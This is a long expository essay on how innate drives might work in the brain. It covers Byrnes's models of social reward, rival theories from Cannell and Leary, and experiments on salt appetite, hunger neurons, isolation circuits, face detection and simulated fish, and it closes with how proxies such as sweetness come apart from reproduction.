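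If Byrnes is right, social drives can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. Suppose you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone. A steering circuit can't use that thought, because it has no representation of a saxophone. It can use a prediction of arousal, pain or pleasure, because it has innate signals for those. Zoe's thoughts can still affect you, but only through the feelings you associate with them.

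### From a feeling to a reward

Byrnes calls the detectors and predictors solid, and he feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the brief readings of other people's feelings. He is much less sure of the specific drives he builds from these parts, which he describes as oversimplified at best. His main example of such a drive is a circuit for compassion and spite.

The circuit starts with how pleased or displeased another person seems. A second quantity, the friend-or-enemy parameter, determines whether her pleasure is good or bad news for you. The third is your own brief burst of arousal on noticing her, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but a simple product captures the main idea:

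r = p × f × a,

where r is the reward, p is her apparent pleasure (from −1 to 1), f is the friend-or-enemy parameter (also from −1 to 1) and a is your arousal (from 0 to 1).

Suppose your boss gives a satisfied nod, so p is 0.5. You are on good terms, so f is 0.6, and a meeting with her matters a lot to you, so your arousal, a, is 0.9. The reward is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. If the same nod comes from an equally friendly neighbour, for whom a is only 0.1, the reward is 0.03. If your boss is an enemy, with f at −0.6, the reward from her nod is −0.27.

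The product leaves out two possible effects. Byrnes suspects that separate groups of neurons represent "friend" and "enemy" and inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do, so switching between friend and enemy could change more than the sign. He also thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself.

Byrnes suggests that the friend-or-enemy parameter shifts toward "friend" when good things happen around someone, for example when they bring you food while you are hungry. He doesn't know of anyone who has found the neurons for this parameter. The Transmitter's *From friend to foe* describes recordings from mice in which threat-responsive neurons in the amygdala fired more strongly in response to a familiar mouse after it turned aggressive. This fits the theory, but a mouse that had simply learned to expect an attack might respond the same way.

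People can also admire a rival or pity a wounded enemy, which seems to conflict with a single parameter. Byrnes thinks the parameter can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another. That may be true, but unless somebody can measure the parameter independently, the theory can fit almost any mixture of feelings.

### Why being liked is rewarding

As described so far, the circuit only rewards you when a friend seems pleased, whatever the reason. Byrnes once thought that the wish to be liked needed its own drive. He now thinks the same circuit produces it, because the circuit tends to be most active when the other person is thinking about you.

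Eye contact is the clearest case. It triggers the social attention reflex and raises your arousal, and someone looking you in the eye is almost certainly thinking about you. Much the same is true when someone turns to face you or comes over and says "hey". A reader asked how a steering circuit could detect that another person wanted your attention. Byrnes answered that it doesn't need to, because that person has learned which sounds and movements make people turn round.

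Suppose Zoe's pleasure gives you a reward of 0.27 when she is looking at you and 0.03 when she is pleased with somebody across the room. The concept "she is pleased" is active both times, but "it is about me" is active only the first time. After enough experience, the learning rule from the juice example will give "she is pleased" a value of 0.03 and "it is about me" a value of 0.24. You will care a little about Zoe's happiness and a great deal about whether she is happy with you, although no circuit has an innate concept of approval.

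The balance between compassion and the wish for admiration should vary between people. Byrnes imagines Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit would mostly be active when others were thinking about her, so she would want admiration more than she felt compassion. Many autistic people, he suggests, react strongly to people at a distance but avoid eye contact because it is overwhelming. This might weaken their wish for admiration but not their compassion. He also expects people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, to care relatively more about status, but he hasn't checked.

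Byrnes used to think that you want someone's admiration in proportion to how much you admire them. He now thinks it depends on how much is at stake when you deal with them, so you can be anxious for praise from a boss you only mildly like. His nine-year-old son works hard to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. This fits the new view, but also the old one, since nine-year-olds don't usually admire four-year-olds.

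### Rita's remark in the circuit

Rita's remark could now hurt you even without an innate concept of a slight. When she turns to you and speaks, she triggers the social attention reflex, which raises your arousal to 0.9. Your cortex infers from her remark that she thinks people with your opinions are stupid. You have found it irritating to deal with people you think are stupid, so the thought of Rita's opinion activates your concept of displeasure. The predictor detects this, and the gate is open. If p is −0.5 and f is 0.6, the reward is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.27.

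The learned part of the brain holds all the knowledge of grammar, politics and Rita, and the steering circuit receives only a sign of displeasure. If you understand the remark only on the way home, it can hurt then, because thinking about Rita can trigger the reflex again. In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes gives the opposite example, in which an important person makes a puzzling comment and you realise an hour later that it was a compliment.

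An insult is harder to explain when the person giving it enjoys it. Rita may enjoy feeling cleverer than you, and her tone may have been cheerful. If your cortex registers her enjoyment, p becomes 0.5 and the insult should be worth 0.27, as if she had praised you. Friendly teasing may work like this, but mockery doesn't. Byrnes could reply that mockery makes her seem like an enemy, and with f at −0.6 her enjoyment is worth −0.27. But something would first have to recognise the mockery and change f. The circuit can explain why you mind someone being displeased with you more easily than why you mind someone enjoying looking down on you.

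### Sympathy, approval and dehumanisation

*Social drives 1* divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, according to whether the other person seems like a friend and whether she is thinking about you.

| | She is thinking about something else | She is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want her to be happy | Approval reward: you want her to be pleased with you |
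| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want her to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight with her |

Sympathy reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, which gives people a reason to help but also a reason to look away. Byrnes lists several ways to stop feeling sympathy, which correspond to parts of the circuit. You can avoid thinking about the person, or see her as a machine, so that the social attention reflex never opens the gate. You can also convince yourself that she is fine, which changes p, that she is an enemy, which reverses f, or that she is unimportant, which lowers a. On this account, people with ordinary sympathy can dehumanise others to escape its discomfort, without needing a separate drive to be cruel.

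Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend when they could think about something else. He suggests that anxiety makes suffering hard to ignore, and that people enjoy imagining how compassionate they would look to others.

Imagined approval matters even more in *Social drives 2*, also from November 2025. Because a thought can trigger the circuit, people can get a small reward by picturing how they look to someone they admire. Byrnes explains pride this way. He guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, which would make the habit difficult to count.

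He also uses imagined approval to explain why people follow norms. Thirteen-year-olds copy 17-year-olds but ignore the tastes of 40-year-olds, as he would expect if they cared mainly about the approval of people they look up to. Someone who is sure nobody will find out may still feel uneasy about breaking a norm, just as they may feel uneasy sitting on a sealed box with a spider in it.

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) explain such unease differently. They distinguish the pursuit of reputation from a "sense of should", a felt obligation to match other people's expectations without aiming at any reward. They take the distinction from Adam Smith, who pointed out that a person who cared only about reputation would want only to appear to follow the norms. Byrnes can explain without a second motive why people follow norms in private, but only by assuming that they react as if someone might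 be watching even when they expect no one to be.

A further problem is explaining why people punish others for breaking norms. If everyone already knows that honest people get angry at liars, you can win approval by getting angry at a liar. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that this explains why the practice continues but not how it started. Byrnes suggested that it starts with ordinary conflicts. For example, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, so Beth begins to seem like an enemy and Alice gets angry. Onlookers learn that anger shows what a person cares about, and people can later use anger to show loyalty to a norm. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how a conflict turns a friend into an enemy.

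Byrnes thinks that one kind of sociopathy comes from low arousal. Because arousal multiplies the circuit's whole output, the theory predicts that such people feel little sympathy and care little about approval, but have normal hunger. They might still want power. In a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes attributes the pursuit of prestige, or admiration, mainly to approval reward, and the pursuit of dominance mainly to a separate drive to make others afraid or submissive.

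One reader of *Social drives 2* reported almost no guilt or concern for others but a very strong wish to be liked. This seems to count against the theory that a single circuit produces both motives. Byrnes suggested that the reader might feel concern without noticing it, or might have learned to avoid sympathy because it was so painful. The reader partly agreed, but thought that years of suppressing painful feelings had also contributed. One person's description can't refute the theory, but it is a reason to measure how often people have one motive without the other.

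### Influence and acceptance as rival explanations

Cannell thinks people mostly learn to seek status, without an innate drive for approval. He thinks the brain has a general drive for empowerment, or having many options for the future. If the outcome of every action is certain, researchers can measure empowerment as log₂ n, where n is the number of different situations an agent could bring about. Suppose Rita's approval would let you bring about 16 situations instead of 4, because she would lend you her car and introduce you to her friends. Her approval would then raise your empowerment from 2 bits to 4.

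Cannell argues that babies learn to control their limbs because control gives them options. The same drive would lead a child to try to control her parents' beliefs about her, which greatly affect what she can do. Over time the useful strategies become habits, and she values a good opinion without thinking about its benefits. This theory is simple because it doesn't require the brain to have special machinery for detecting approval. It also easily accounts for Rita's cheerful insult, because someone who thinks you are stupid is less likely to listen to you, whether or not she enjoys insulting you.

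Byrnes objects that a baby often can't tell what will give it more options. Even an adult would need to know where she was going to judge whether carrying lock picks would help her or get her arrested. He also argues that if people sought status only because it was useful, their desire for it should not vary so much, or in ways that seem to depend on their genes. Cannell replies that genes could change the strength of general drives, such as curiosity relative to the desire for control. That is a fair reply, because heritability can't settle this question, just as it didn't settle Miller's dispute with Turner and Pope.

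Sociometer theory, proposed by the psychologist Mark Leary in the 1990s, holds that self-esteem works like a fuel gauge for how much other people accept you. In the theory, when your self-esteem falls, you feel bad and try to repair your relationships. In experiments by Leary and colleagues, people felt worse about themselves when they believed a group had chosen to exclude them, but not when they believed the exclusion was random. The theory proposes a purpose for self-esteem but doesn't specify how the brain recognises acceptance, so it is compatible with either Byrnes's circuit or Cannell's general drive.

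The three accounts still lead to different expectations in some cases.

| Case | Byrnes | Cannell | Leary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger you will never meet again looks you in the eye and praises you | Rewarding, because eye contact raises arousal | Less rewarding once you learn that such praise leads nowhere | Rewarding if it suggests that others would accept you |
| A furious coach keeps you in the team | Unpleasant while she glares at you | Welcome if a place in the team gives you more options | Self-esteem should hold up |
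| A drug reduces brief bursts of arousal | Sympathy and the wish for approval weaken together | No special reason for sympathy to weaken | Self-esteem should still follow acceptance |

The drug experiment would be the most useful of these tests, because it would check a specific prediction that only Byrnes's theory makes. The drug would need to leave general alertness and the ability to understand other people intact, since losing either could also make someone indifferent to approval.

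Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments can settle much. A reader of *Social drives 1* suggested testing whether stage fright rises with the number of faces a performer looks at. Byrnes said he could explain a correlation in either direction, because looking at the audience might cause fear and frightened performers might look away. He is right about the correlation, but the reader also suggested having the audience wear masks or look elsewhere. If researchers randomly assigned performers to such audiences, fear could not determine how many faces were visible.

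He would rather look for the neurons by finding a brainstem detector for faces, tracing the cells that receive its output, and studying those cells one group at a time. If silencing one group made an animal indifferent to how its companions felt or reacted to it, but no less keen to explore and control its surroundings, a general drive for influence would poorly explain its social behaviour.

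## What experiments on animals and infants show

Researchers can record from some of the cells that these theories depend on, and can switch them on and off, but they have made much more progress on appetite than on the wish for social acceptance. The clearest results concern salt, because experimenters can give a rat a bodily need it has never had and see what it suddenly wants.

### Wanting a taste that was always disgusting

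If a cue's value is only a record of past rewards, the cue can't become attractive until something good has followed it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third by nothing. Touching the levers didn't change what followed. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

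After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that imitate a sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without squirts. As soon as the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They treated the other levers as before. More than 80 per cent of the rats also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes pleasant. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever partly repelled them again, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the test day.

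The learning rule from the juice example can't produce this result. If the lever had a learned value of −1 and the salt was now worth 1, the lever's value would start to rise only when the rat tasted the salt again. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would take seven tastes for the lever's value to rise above zero, but the rats had not tasted the salt since its value changed.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have stored what the lever predicted, a salty taste, separately from how good or bad that taste had been. A formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) shows why. Leaving out rewards further in the future, a cue's attractiveness is

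V = r + log κ,

where r is its learned value and κ represents the state of the body. In the state in which the animal learned about the cue, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −2 and the shortage raises log κ to 5, V becomes 3. But if the same κ applied to every lever, the one that predicted nothing would have gone from 0 to 5, and the rats went on ignoring it. So κ has to depend on which taste a lever predicts, and the rat's brain needs a record of that taste. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* cites earlier work suggesting that taste and bodily state do add together in roughly this way.

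Dayan and Berridge describe a possible explanation that is simpler than planning and goes back to Pavlov, in which the lever comes to trigger some of the brain activity that salt on the tongue would cause. An innate circuit that makes salt attractive when the body is short of it would then respond to the lever much as it responds to salt. This is close to Byrnes's idea of a learned predictor, with the taste of salt as the innate signal. The substitution can't be complete, because when the arrival of another rat predicts food, a hungry rat approaches and grooms the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

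Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be worth approaching. But that wouldn't explain why the change was specific to salt, and experiments without levers have found a similar effect. Rats short of sodium will drink a bitter or sour liquid that researchers once mixed with salt, even when it no longer contains any.

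The instant change may not extend to every kind of decision. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats had to choose an action by remembering what each action had earned them. These rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it while their bodies were short of it. This limit matters less for the hungry person thinking about a restaurant, since she has eaten while hungry thousands of times.

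It's also unclear which brain mechanism is responsible. In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active cells. It increased most when rats that were short of sodium encountered the lever, by about 1,700 per cent in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum involved in reward. Many theories would attribute this to dopamine, a chemical signal that is important in motivation. But in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens didn't change rats' appetite for salt, although it did affect how much water they drank. The response to a cue for salt might still depend on dopamine even if the appetite for salt itself doesn't.

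The result confirms that salt is a problem for the simplest version of shard theory, whatever the mechanism. It also fits Keramati and Gutkin's suggestion that animals can calculate a food's value when they need it.

### Hunger cells that respond before the first bite

Food on the other side of a cage doesn't change an animal's blood or gut, so a hunger circuit that monitored only the body shouldn't react to it. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded from AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become more active when the body is short of energy. Activating these neurons artificially makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. The researchers gave them a protein that glows more brightly when the cells fire, and measured the light through an optical fibre.

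When the researchers gave a pellet to mice that had fasted overnight, the signal began to fall at once, and on average 96 per cent of the change was over before the first bite. They had expected the cells to quieten gradually as a meal took effect. The table shows the average change five minutes after each item appeared, or two minutes for the peanut butter that was out of reach.

| Mouse and item | Change in AgRP signal |
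|---|---|
| Hungry, ordinary pellet | −37% |
| Hungry, peanut butter | −54% |
| Hungry, peanut butter it could see and smell but not reach | −39% |
| Hungry, rubber stopper | +5% |
| Fed, ordinary pellet | −5% |
| Fed, peanut butter | −24% |

These cells therefore receive information about food in the outside world, but it is unclear whether the mice had to learn that information. The cells responded to pellets in the first trial, but adult laboratory mice presumably know their ordinary food well. The cells also responded to chocolate the first time, although it was new to the mice. Mice might have an innate detector for the smell of rich food, or chocolate might smell enough like something they had already eaten. The response became faster with experience, with most of the change taking about 40 seconds in the first trial and 17 seconds by the fourth.

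Smell is one likely route. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) reports that food odours activate a group of cells that reduce eating when researchers switch them on. An arbitrary signal would be a better test of learning, because animals can't have evolved a response to it. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* (2015) recorded electrical firing directly in mice that had learned to lick a spout for liquid food. It varied the delay between the spout's arrival and the food's to separate responses to the cue from responses to eating, and found that an AgRP neuron's firing dropped sharply once the mouse was feeding.

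The early drop in AgRP activity behaves like a forecast. It lasts only if the mouse goes on to eat, and putting nutrients straight into the stomach can also quieten the cells. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, AgRP activity would reflect the drive the mouse expects to have after the meal, D(H + K̂), more than its present drive, D(H).

The results from fed mice don't quite fit the theory. An animal already at its set point should expect a meal to take it further away, so peanut butter should have increased the expected drive. Instead, the signal fell by 24 per cent. The theory would need its extra bonus for very palatable food to explain this. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that AgRP neurons mainly drive the search for food and can therefore go quiet once the mouse has found some. Hunger continues after food is found, so other circuits must keep the animal interested in eating.

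Predictions also affect how the body prepares for a meal. In the preprint *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis*, Litvak, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the insular cortex, which is important for sensing the body's internal state, and found a brief burst of activity there just before a meal began. The body needed this burst to release insulin in anticipation of food and to keep glucose and fats at normal levels afterwards.

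Kulveit's theory requires the cortex to make predictions about the body that reach its regulatory systems, so this evidence gives the theory some support. But it doesn't show that the concept of food forms through such predictions, because the cortex could have learned what food is in some other way and only then connected it to insulin.

### Company as a need

The theories in the last two sections suggested that the brain might have circuits for company like those for hunger. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) looked for one in mice. They separated adult sisters who had lived together, kept them alone for up to five days, and then reunited them. In all six strains they tried, mice spent more time interacting after isolation. The effect grew with the length of the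 isolation, then levelled off after about five days. An hour together satisfied the need built up over those five days.

The researchers then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a small area of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. One group of cells was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when its companion returned. A second group was active during the reunion. Most cells in the second group are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the first, so company could switch off the signal for loneliness.

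When the researchers used light to activate the isolation cells in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided the part of the cage where this happened, which suggests that the cells' activity is unpleasant. Silencing the isolation cells in isolated mice made the mice less eager for company. Activating the reunion cells also made mice less eager for company, but silencing them didn't make the mice more sociable. Either the researchers had missed some of the reunion cells or the brain has other ways to register that the animal has had enough company.

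A steering circuit for company needs a way to detect company, and in these mice the main signal was touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider for three days reacted to a reunion as if they had been completely alone. Blind mice showed the usual rebound, and so did mice whose pheromone-sensing organ couldn't detect pheromones. But when a drug dulled the sense of touch, reunited mice took longer to be satisfied.

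Soft cloth could partly replace the company of another mouse. After running 30 times through a tunnel lined with cloth, isolated mice were less eager for company, while bare tunnels had no such effect. Soft touch inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation cells, though only 15 were recorded, and excited about a third of the reunion cells. Cloth can therefore act on this drive without providing company, as saccharin acts on hunger without providing food. Khan's simulated animals, whose need for company depended only on the number of touches, were therefore more realistic than they seemed.

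Mice of another strain had a weaker rebound and no preference for cloth, so touch may matter less to them. The study also left out males because they tend to fight or mate. Researchers disagree about how isolation affects appetite. Liu and colleagues found that isolated mice lost weight, and that signals from the isolation cells to the feeding circuits reduced eating. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* (2025) found that mice ate more after a short isolation, and that those that ate most also showed the strongest preference for company. It also found that activity in the insular cortex during isolation affects how much a mouse prefers company later, so the insular cortex probably takes part in this drive as well.

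Something similar may happen in people. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* describes a 2020 study by Tomova and colleagues, in which people who had spent time alone showed midbrain activity like that of people who had fasted. The researchers likened it to craving. But further forward in the brain, social cues activated the caudate, part of the striatum, while food cues activated the nucleus accumbens. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* reports that isolation raised people's loneliness ratings by about 13 points and fasting raised their hunger ratings by about 33. Fasting didn't make them lonelier and isolation didn't make them hungrier, so the two states seem to be separate.

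These human results are weaker evidence for an innate drive than the mouse study. An adult has learned over many years that other people are useful and entertaining, and might crave company for those reasons. Activity in the same part of the midbrain doesn't show that the craving is innate, because that region also responds to many things people have learned to want.

A simple set point also predicts that an animal will want company more the longer it goes without, which holds for a few days but not for longer periods. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that the effects of isolation stay much the same from one hour to one week, while different effects appear after at least two weeks and get worse with time. The authors suggest dividing the two at the point where isolation stops making animals friendlier and starts making them antisocial. Tomova's participants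 showed a hint of this too, as those who were already chronically lonely had a weaker midbrain response and reported less craving. The set point may fall, as it did in Khan's stressed animals, or lonely people may have learned to expect little from company.

### Company without acceptance

A person can have company and still not feel accepted, for example at dinner with people who dislike them. Liu's isolation cells respond to whether another mouse is present, so equivalent cells in a person would probably be silent throughout such a dinner. All the companions in the main experiments were familiar sisters, so the researchers had no reason to distinguish being touched from being welcome.

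The human studies have the same gap, because they deprived people of contact without giving them any reason to think less of themselves, and then asked about loneliness. Leary's experiments on exclusion come closer to filling it, but he measured self-esteem, which provides little evidence about the circuit responsible.

The need for acceptance may have grown out of a need for company, since an animal that its group rejects will soon be alone. If so, the older circuit could supply a teaching signal. When a child's friends ignore her and she ends up playing by herself, her isolation cells would become active, and she would learn to dread whatever came before. This would give acceptance a bodily signal of its own, which Kulveit's method lacked. But it would explain the sting of Rita's remark only indirectly, through a learned expectation that contempt leads to being left alone.

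### Newborns, monkeys and faces

The theories of Byrnes, Cannell and the nativists all rely on innate detectors for other members of the species. The best-known evidence for such detectors comes from human newborns. *Fast Detector/First Responder* reviews studies in which babies turned toward face-like patterns almost immediately after birth. The cortex is immature at that age, so one influential theory holds that structures below it direct the newborn's gaze toward faces, and that the cortex gradually learns to recognise them. This theory resembles Byrnes's model of imprinting in goslings.

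Babies' preference for faces could come from an innate preference for any pattern with more detail in its upper half, because eyes and eyebrows take up more of a face than the mouth does. The distinction hardly matters in a baby's daily life, since most of the patterns of this kind that a baby sees up close are faces, but it matters more for a theory that depends on a reliable signal of another person's presence.

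The superior colliculus is the obvious place to look for such a detector. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 cells near the surface of the monkey colliculus, of which 216 responded to pictures. These cells reacted fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, faster than to photographs or line drawings of faces. Blurring the pictures made no difference. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, suggest that the colliculus contains an innate template for the basic layout of eyes, nose and mouth.

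Other researchers interpret such responses more cautiously. *Saccadic "inhibition" unveils the late influence of image content on oculomotor programming* cites evidence that cells in the colliculus respond more strongly to objects in general than to visual noise, so the region may detect many kinds of objects. However, *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023) compared faces with other objects and found a preference for faces. It appeared within 50 milliseconds, well before the face-selective areas of the cortex respond, and the cells' activity distinguished faces from other objects about 80 per cent of the time.

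Suppose a detector built from these cells recognised 80 per cent of faces and wrongly responded to 20 per cent of everything else. If one object in ten was a face, it would pick out 8 faces and 18 other things from every 100 objects, so more than two thirds of its labels would be wrong. Ullman's program learned to recognise hands with only about a third of its labels wrong, so a learner using this detector would probably also need help from voices, movement or smell.

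Yu and colleagues also temporarily shut down the lateral geniculate nucleus, through which most signals from the eyes reach the visual cortex. The colliculus then lost nearly all its visual responses, including those to faces, even though it has its own connection to the eyes. Its preference for faces therefore seems to depend on signals that have passed through the early visual cortex. This casts doubt on the idea of a separate route, and it is a problem for Byrnes if the cortex learns from scratch.

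These findings don't rule out an innate face detector in the colliculus. The early visual cortex may develop so similarly in every monkey that a fixed circuit can rely on it. Turner considered the same idea for later stages of vision and doubted it. The colliculus could also depend more on the eyes at birth and more on the cortex later. Shutting down the relay removed responses to everything, so it doesn't show where the preference for faces comes from. The monkeys had also seen many faces before the recordings, so recordings from newborn monkeys that had never seen a face would be much more informative about what is innate.

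In a recent preprint, *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) identified one group of cells that quickly responds more to threatening expressions and another that responds more to fearful ones after a delay. This makes the colliculus more relevant to social acceptance. If some of this selectivity is innate, a steering circuit could tell a hostile companion from a frightened one without any concept of hostility. That would help explain how a child could learn from the first angry faces she sees. Such a circuit wouldn't detect contempt behind a pleasant expression, and the experiments don't show how much the monkeys had learned.

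### Fish that learn to shoal

An animal might become sociable without any innate detector for its own kind. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) put neural networks into simulated fish and raised them in virtual copies of the tanks that earlier researchers had used for real zebrafish. Each fish saw the tank through a camera on its head. Its only reward was for curiosity, or seeking experiences it couldn't yet predict, and nothing in the program referred to other fish.

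They started to form groups anyway. To compare them with real fish, the researchers used a simple rule that describes how zebrafish turn. For a fraction p of the time, a fish picks one of its companions at random and turns toward it, and for the rest of the time it is equally likely to turn either way. If N₁ companions are on its left and N₂ on its right, the probability that it turns left is

P = p · N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p)/2.

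In real zebrafish, p rises from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult therefore turns left with a probability of 0.77 when all three companions are on its left, and 0.59 when two are on the left and one is on the right. In the simulated fish, p rose similarly during training and ended at least as high as in real adults, with all four versions of curiosity that the researchers tried.

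The simulated fish also came to prefer their own group. McGraw and colleagues raised four orange fish in one white cup and four blue fish in another, then stopped all learning and let each fish choose between the two colours. Most spent nearly all their time near the colour they had grown up with. Real zebrafish in a similar test spent about 62 per cent of their time that way. Simulated fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and those with a much weaker curiosity reward showed less preference than the others.

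McGraw and colleagues think that curiosity makes young animals sociable because companions are the least predictable things they see. They conclude that social behaviour didn't require specially evolved machinery. This seriously challenges the inference that a species has an innate social drive because its young reliably flock together. It also supports Cannell's general approach, although he favours a drive for influence over the future rather than curiosity.

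The experiment shows that curiosity is enough to produce grouping in this setting, but real fish may group through a different mechanism. In a bare white cup, a fish has little to watch except other fish. Groups also formed when the researchers repeated the test in a virtual ocean with drifting particles and moving light, but those fish never had to eat or avoid predators. Real zebrafish follow the rule above, under which three companions on one side attract a fish no more than one would, whereas the simulated fish were drawn more strongly to three.

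The preference also depended on stopping the fish from learning at the right moment. Curiosity should fade as companions become familiar, so a fish that kept learning might come to prefer the unfamiliar colour. McGraw and colleagues reasonably compare this halt in learning to the critical periods of real animals, but the need for it means that curiosity alone is not enough to produce a lasting attachment.

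Experiments on mice provide some evidence against extending this explanation to mammals. In Liu's experiments, isolated mice became less interested in meeting new mice, but they should have preferred new mice if curiosity were driving them. Running through a cloth tunnel 30 times reduced their need for company, even though the experience isn't very surprising by the end. At least in that strain, mice seem to need physical contact for its own sake.

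Researchers could easily test whether curiosity alone explains the attachment by raising simulated or real animals with both a companion and an equally unpredictable machine. If it does, the animals should become just as attached to the machine. Whatever the result, the fish learned only to stay near one another. They were not rewarded for being liked, and they would have found an unpredictable bully as interesting as a friend.

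### Testing for a need to be accepted

All these experiments are consistent with Turner's limit on genes, because each circuit could get its teaching signal from something the senses detect, such as salt, the smell of food or a touch on the skin. The salt and hunger results favour theories in which fixed circuits respond to a learned prediction depending on the state of the body. Byrnes, Kulveit, and Keramati and Gutkin all accept some version of that, so these results don't distinguish between their theories. Liu's results in mice favour an innate drive for contact, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect, while the results from simulated fish favour general drives. The face recordings give some support to innate detectors, but that support weakened after researchers shut down the route through the cortex.

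None of these studies varied acceptance while keeping company the same, but Liu's method could be adapted to do so. After a few days alone, a mouse could return either to companions that tolerate it or to companions that repeatedly drive it away. Researchers would compare reunions with similar amounts of touch. If the isolation cells stopped firing in both cases, they would be tracking company. If they stayed active when the mouse was unwelcome, the circuit would be receiving information about something closer to acceptance, and researchers could trace where that information came from. Hostile touch is also painful, so they would need to check that pain alone didn't keep the cells active.

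The salt experiment suggests a better design for experiments on people. Volunteers could first learn that one picture comes before a few minutes with a stranger who ignores them, and that another comes before a sincere compliment from somebody they will never meet. They would then spend a day either alone or among people who share their meals but ignore everything they say. Afterwards, researchers would show them each picture again, with nothing following it, and measure how much it attracted them.

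If acceptance is a separate need, a day of being ignored should make the picture for the compliment much more attractive than it makes the picture for company. A day alone should make company more attractive. Cannell would expect little change in the value of a compliment that brings no further benefit, unless the volunteers had a strong habit of valuing praise. Such habits are the main weakness of the design, because every adult has been ignored before, whereas the rats had never been short of sodium.

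## What happens to drives when surroundings or concepts change

An innate drive can go wrong because an animal's surroundings change, because its cortex starts storing a concept differently, or because a person adopts a new ontology. A change of surroundings can stop a drive from promoting reproduction even if the brain works exactly as before. The other two changes happen inside the world model and could break the connection between the drive and the concept it acts on.

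### When a proxy parts from reproduction

A scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything people's distant ancestors ate. The taste detectors respond correctly, since the sugar is there and the body gets the energy that the taste predicts. But eating such food no longer leads to more descendants, a link the brain never measured. Saccharin breaks an earlier link, the one between taste and energy, because its sweetness doesn't predict energy.

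Contraception also leaves the brain's part of the link intact. People who use condoms usually know what condoms do, but sexual pleasure doesn't depend on whether conception follows. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, imagines agents who care only about inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Such agents wouldn't bother with sex that involved birth control, and would stop eating sweets once sweets harmed their survival or reproduction. Separating sex from reproduction isn't entirely modern, though. Cannell says in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that people have had something like condoms for at least 5,000 years.

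Some failures begin in the innate detector. *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws* contrasts hunger, which leaves a person to work out that there is cheese in the fridge, with a fixed urge such as "mate with anything that has a red dot on it". Herring gull chicks have a similar urge, since they beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call the rod a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that produces a stronger response than the natural one.

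Natural selection can only test a detector on things that animals encounter in nature. Suppose that the contrast of real bills varies between 0.5 and 1, and that a chick responds in proportion to contrast. This works well for every real bill, but a rod with a contrast of 3 will produce three times as strong a response as the highest-contrast bill. A detector that responded less to contrasts above 1 would avoid this mistake, but it would not have helped chicks in nature, where no bill has a contrast that high.

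When a gosling follows a boot, its innate detector has responded to a poor match for its mother, and its learned predictor has then learned that match accurately. The predictor stops learning after the critical period, so seeing the mother the next day can't correct the error. One reader of Byrnes's model recalled studies by Eckhard Hess in which young birds imprinted more strongly the more they had run towards an object. If this is right, goslings should imprint less strongly on a stationary boot than on one worn by someone walking.

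A cue can also be missing rather than misleading. Cannell points out that the usual inhibition of attraction between relatives can fail in those who grew up apart. They never had the shared childhood that would have raised the kinship index, and telling them that they are related does not supply that cue.

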